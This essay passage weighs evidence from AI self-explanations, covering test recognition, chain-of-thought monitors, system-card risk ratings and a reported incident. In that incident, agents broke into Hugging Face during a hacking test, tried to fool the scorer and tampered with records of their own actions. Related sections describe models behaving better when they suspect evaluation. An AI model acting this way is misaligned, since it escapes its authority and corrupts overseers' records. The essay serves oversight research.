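A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so a hospital that starts with even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 99 to exceed it. The test of rewriting a record so that it no longer resembled the textbook case had a ratio of 3. Four independent tests of that strength give a combined ratio of 3⁴ = 81, which is too low, while five give 243 and raise the probability to 0.996. A hospital that starts at a probability of 0.9 needs a ratio of more than 11, which three tests provide. Because a higher starting probability can reduce the number of tests needed from five to three, the hospital should base it on evidence, such as how often the model's explanations of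 similar ratings have turned out to be true.

The hospital can also lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. If doctors review every rating and this cuts the loss from 99 times the gain to 4 times, p only has to exceed 0.8, and two tests are enough. A false explanation does no harm if the true one would have led to the same decision. For example, if the textbook is up to date, the hospital may not care whether the model recalls it.

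### Tests that share a flaw

As with repeated explanations from the same model, the hospital can multiply the ratios only if the tests are independent.

Suppose true explanations pass each test 90% of the time and false ones pass 30% of the time overall. In one in ten of the false cases, though, the model is following a hint in the doctor's note, which every test leaves in place, so the explanation passes as often as a true one. Five passes then have a likelihood ratio of 9.9, instead of the 243 they would have if the passes were independent. Adding more tests of this kind can't raise the ratio above 10, because none of them can distinguish following the hint from using the figures. A test that deletes the note could, so adding one would help more than adding a hundred that keep it.

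The philosopher William Wimsatt discussed this problem in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He called a result robust if people can reach it by several independent methods. Such a result is more trustworthy because a mistake in one method is unlikely to recur in the others. But he warned that methods can seem independent when they aren't. His example was a family of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. The models all implied that group selection hardly matters in evolution, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak, so their agreement was much less convincing than it seemed.

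Tests of self-explanations can share assumptions. Two tests that delete words can both fail because the model reacts to the gap. If the same language model judges the results of five tests, it may make the same error in all five. A better pair is changing the blood pressure in a patient's record and patching activations inside the network, since the patch leaves the text unchanged. Even these two tests can miss the same problem if researchers run both on the same fifty patients.

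### Four decisions

People use explanations for decisions with very different thresholds, and these decisions also depend on different readings of "the model's real reasoning".

| Decision | Readings that matter | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding leads | Any | The explanation itself, if someone will check it |
| Debugging | Input features, and internal steps if the repair changes the network | Counterfactual inputs, then the repair's results on new cases |
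| Attributing an incident | Internal and written steps in that run | Complete records, and tests that separate rival causes |
| Clearing a system for use | Standing disposition, and internal steps for untested conditions | Several independent kinds of test with known error rates, in the conditions of use |

An engineer looking for leads can act on an explanation that is probably wrong. If checking a false lead wastes an hour and checking a true one saves forty, an explanation is worth checking when its probability of being true is above 1/41, or about 0.02. Almost any sensible explanation meets that threshold. The engineer should still compare it with other leads, because a fluent explanation can draw attention away from a better idea.

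Debugging needs more evidence, but testing a repair provides some of it. Suppose the model's explanation for a wrong rating is that it misread the units of the blood pressure. The engineer can convert the units and see whether the rating changes. If it does, and the same conversion corrects other patients' ratings, the explanation has passed a fairly severe test. This justifies changing how the hospital enters blood pressure. Retraining the network to fix a supposed internal step requires stronger evidence, because it could alter many other ratings.

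Attributing an incident means finding out what happened in one particular run. Running the model again may not show this, because it can write something different. But with the exact saved text and the original weights, researchers can recompute the activations at any point and intervene there. They also need a list of possible causes, because if they blame the wrong one, the real one goes unfixed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The agent's actions alone don't show what it knew, so this rating depends on evidence about its reasoning.

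The hardest decision is whether to clear a system for use, because it covers inputs that nobody has tested and a mistake may affect thousands of people. A true explanation of one patient's rating barely helps. Suppose instead that the hospital checks the explanations of 300 randomly chosen ratings and finds none that are false. If 1% of all explanations were false, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the hospital can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are false. But this assumes that the check catches every false explanation and that future patients resemble those in the sample. Evidence from inside the model could help with unfamiliar patients, though researchers can so far trace circuits for only a small share of prompts.

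### Admissions and reassurances

A model's admission of a fault can be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose the hospital asks whether the doctor's note influenced a rating. In this invented example, the model admits the influence 20% of the time when the note mattered and wrongly reports it 1% of the time when the note didn't. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that the note mattered from 0.5 to 0.95. A denial has a ratio of 0.99/0.80 ≈ 1.24, which raises the probability that the note didn't matter from 0.5 to only 0.55.

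The difference comes from training on approval, which gives models little reason to confess to faults they don't have. Leading questions shrink it. If a doctor writes, "You just followed my note, didn't you?", a model that tends to agree with its users may well say yes. If such questions raise true admissions to 30% and false ones to 15%, the ratio falls from 20 to 2.

The two answers also lead to different actions. The hospital will usually investigate after an admission, which takes little effort, but stop looking after a reassurance. So reassurance often has to meet a higher threshold, even though it is the weaker evidence. It deserves more weight only when tests have shown that the model discloses most real influences, and disclosure rates for planted hints differ widely between models and judges.

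### When a model recognises the test

All these likelihood ratios come from tests, so they apply in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's pre-release testing, gives some reason to doubt that it does. Futurism reported that the model sometimes remarked on suspicious features of extreme or contrived scenarios and speculated that it was being tested. It then generally behaved unusually well. Anthropic wrote that this "complicates our interpretation" of those evaluations, and suggested that earlier models might have recognised tests as fictional and merely played along.

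Pan, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, adds that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and that this seems to have caused some of its apparent improvement. The same problem occurs outside Anthropic's evaluations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research digest, describes a training method called deliberative alignment that made models scheme much less. Part of that improvement also came from models recognising they were being tested.

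A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if a faulty model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a faulty model hides the influence of doctors' notes in 30% of its explanations, while a sound one never does. The faulty model would get a clean record on ten tests only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% of the time, so a clean record favours the sound model by a likelihood ratio of about 35. Now suppose the faulty model recognises eight tests in ten and discloses the influence in those. It then hides the influence in only 6% of tests and gets a clean record 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of the time, which reduces the likelihood ratio to about 1.9.

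A hospital can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by using real records and the prompts its doctors actually use, at unannounced times. It can also compare the explanations in its tests with those in its ordinary logs. If the model mentions doctors' notes much more often in the tests, the test results don't apply to ordinary use. Developers can intervene on the recognition itself, as Anthropic's researchers did when they inhibited Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated and examined the effects on its behaviour. This is a better test than asking the model whether it believed the scenario, though it depends on finding the right representations.

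### Monitoring without a full explanation

Some researchers think overseers can do a lot without knowing how a model reached its answers. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should have automated monitors read models' written reasoning for signs of an intention to misbehave. They said this can work because a model may have to write out its reasoning to succeed at hard tasks, and may tend to do so even on easier ones. They admitted that a monitor would miss some misbehaviour.

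In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI define a model's monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from the information available to the monitor. They score this by multiplying the share of bad runs that the monitor flags by the share of good runs that it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors with access to the chain of thought generally did better than those with access only to actions and final outputs.

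Suppose that one run in a thousand involves cheating, and that a monitor catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, but because cheating is rare, only about 8% of flagged runs involve it. A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but not the conclusion that the model cheated. Among unflagged runs, about one in 9,900 involves cheating. An overseer can use these figures without knowing whether any sentence in the reasoning is true.

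Relying on a method in this way has respectable philosophical support. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends approximate explanations of the models that scientists use for research. Oh draws on Juan Durán's view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow its steps. Oh also cites Emily Sullivan, who argues that scientists turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one by finding evidence that links the model to what they are studying, and that they don't need to understand everything inside the model. However, Oh deliberately excludes generative models. When a model explains itself, it is also the thing under study, so the linking evidence has to come from tests of the model, such as a monitor's measured error rates.

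Those error rates may not hold for new kinds of misbehaviour, because researchers measure them on kinds they already know about and a model may write differently when it does something new. A chain of thought may also predict cheating without causing it, and the prediction can fail if training changes what the model writes. For example, if developers reward models for innocent-looking reasoning, models may learn to write it and cheat anyway. Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile partly for this reason.

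Changes in how developers build models could also weaken it. Pan warns that some architectures would let models do much more of their reasoning in internal states instead of text, and wants companies to disclose how much their own models can reason this way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that if models' accounts are systematically unfaithful, overseeing their written reasoning gives only an "illusion of transparency".

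Monitoring requires an explanation's text to be correlated with the model's behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than truth. If an explanation gives a false source for a forbidden calculation but includes the calculation itself, a monitor can still use it. Herrewijnen and colleagues underrate this difference when they treat monitoring as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility and therefore not in need of separate discussion. However, a correlation doesn't show what the behaviour depends on, so an overseer can't tell from monitoring which repair will work.

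### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. They want doctors to treat a model's explanation as an argument to examine. A medical system might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could also argue for different views, with a person deciding between them.

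One proposal is to test experimentally whether explanations improve people's decisions. One group would get the explanations and another would get none or simpler ones, and researchers would compare the groups' accuracy, speed, workload and confidence. They would also count how often people overrule a correct answer.

These experiments would answer a useful question, but Herrewijnen and colleagues make two claims that seem to conflict. They say that an explanation's value as an argument doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion, and also that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The claims can both be right if they apply to different actions. Suppose the model tells a doctor that a patient's blood pressure is 165 and that this raises his risk. The doctor can check the record and the medical literature, and treat the patient accordingly, without knowing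 whether the model used the reading. But if the doctor infers from the explanation that the model will handle the next patient's blood pressure properly, the explanation has to describe how the model actually reached its conclusion.

An explanation can do harm even when it is only an argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, an effect one group of researchers calls "adversarial helpfulness". A doctor who can check every claim is partly protected against this, but a patient may have no protection. An experiment that measures only average performance could miss the problem, just as it would give a high score to Jacovi and Goldberg's system of meaningless highlights. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the model is wrong.

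Another proposal is to use a more faithful method to get a result, such as a measured ranking of input features, and have a language model put that result into plain words. The evidence then comes from the measurement. But the translation can leave out causes or invent them, so Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting its format and checking it against the original result. They also accept that self-explanations aren't enough for autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, which need stronger guarantees and monitoring.

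### What developers conclude in their system cards

The *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, said of reasoning faithfulness that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations". Anthropic still released the model, under safeguards it calls the AI Safety Level 3 Standard. This may have been reasonable, because the case for release didn't depend on the model's explanations being true. The company had tested the model's behaviour in many situations, reviewed what it did during training, and examined its internal representations. But customers who wanted to rely on the model's accounts of its own reasoning had no measured error rate for those accounts.

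Several 2026 system cards summarize their conclusions about alignment in words such as "low". Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated very low, and reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Such a comparison saves a lot of work, but if the tests of Fable 5 missed something, similar tests of Opus 5 would probably miss it too.

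By September, Anthropic was rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The disclosures lowered the starting odds that a model is safe, so the same test results now rightly support a weaker conclusion. A clearance can therefore depend heavily on background beliefs that no test of the particular model has checked. Because "low" and "very low" aren't probabilities, nobody outside the company can compare them with the threshold, L/(L + B).

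### Inferring motives after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. They worked at OpenAI for six days on METR's behalf and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

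The agents might have wanted to steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored. To reach this conclusion, they had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour and tag every motive that each one expressed:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
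| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows do little to distinguish the rival motives because most agents expressed both, so the analysis agents also picked a primary motive for each participant. Around 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues note that the two motives often overlapped, since an agent could want the records in order to learn about the scorer.

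The agents' situation is better evidence than the tags. Many were already confident that their tasks couldn't be solved in the intended way, and had found another way to produce the required answers. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. An agent in that position has little use for an answer key and a strong reason to find out how the scorer works. This motive also fits the agents' other joint projects, many of which aimed to fool the scorer.

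There is also some reason to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. A search for agents that manipulated their own chains of thought to fool the scorer found none, and agents often wrote things that counted against them. One noted that the break-in was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This unprompted admission deserves far more weight than a statement that the agent had believed the break-in was allowed.

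The investigators acknowledged that they hadn't had time to check the tags in detail and that they depended heavily on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the break-in were instances of the same model. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, but this wasn't an independent check because both analysts were of the same kind.

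Wijk and colleagues had a better check on whether records were missing. They took 100 messages that the agents had sent each other, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and matched six more to a likely sender. A separate method estimated that resets of the agents' machines had erased 3–4% of their activity, which was consistent with the tracing. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30% of the activity. The agreement between the two methods makes it unlikely that much of the activity is missing from the records, but it doesn't test what the agents wanted.

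The most serious gap is that the investigators couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. They therefore couldn't test whether a copy would stop pursuing Hugging Face if told exactly how the scorer worked. One important coordinator seemed to stop pursuing it after other agents failed to find a link to the test's targets. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

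If the conclusion is about the agents' written steps, it has good support, since many agents did give the scorer as a reason. It is plausible to infer that this was the main reason for most of them, but the error rate of that inference is unknown. The inference would still be good enough for debugging. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit as intended, and removing those would be a sensible repair even if the agents' motives were more mixed than the tags suggest.

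The reassuring findings deserve less confidence. A scan of the transcripts found only rare and weak reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. But an early scan for deception had missed agents tampering with the records of their own actions, and a later, more specific search found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out stronger cases of deception.

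These findings also weren't enough to clear the model for use. The investigation's agreed scope left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Researchers would also need to run the model in new situations, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and says that even its own researchers can't use it.
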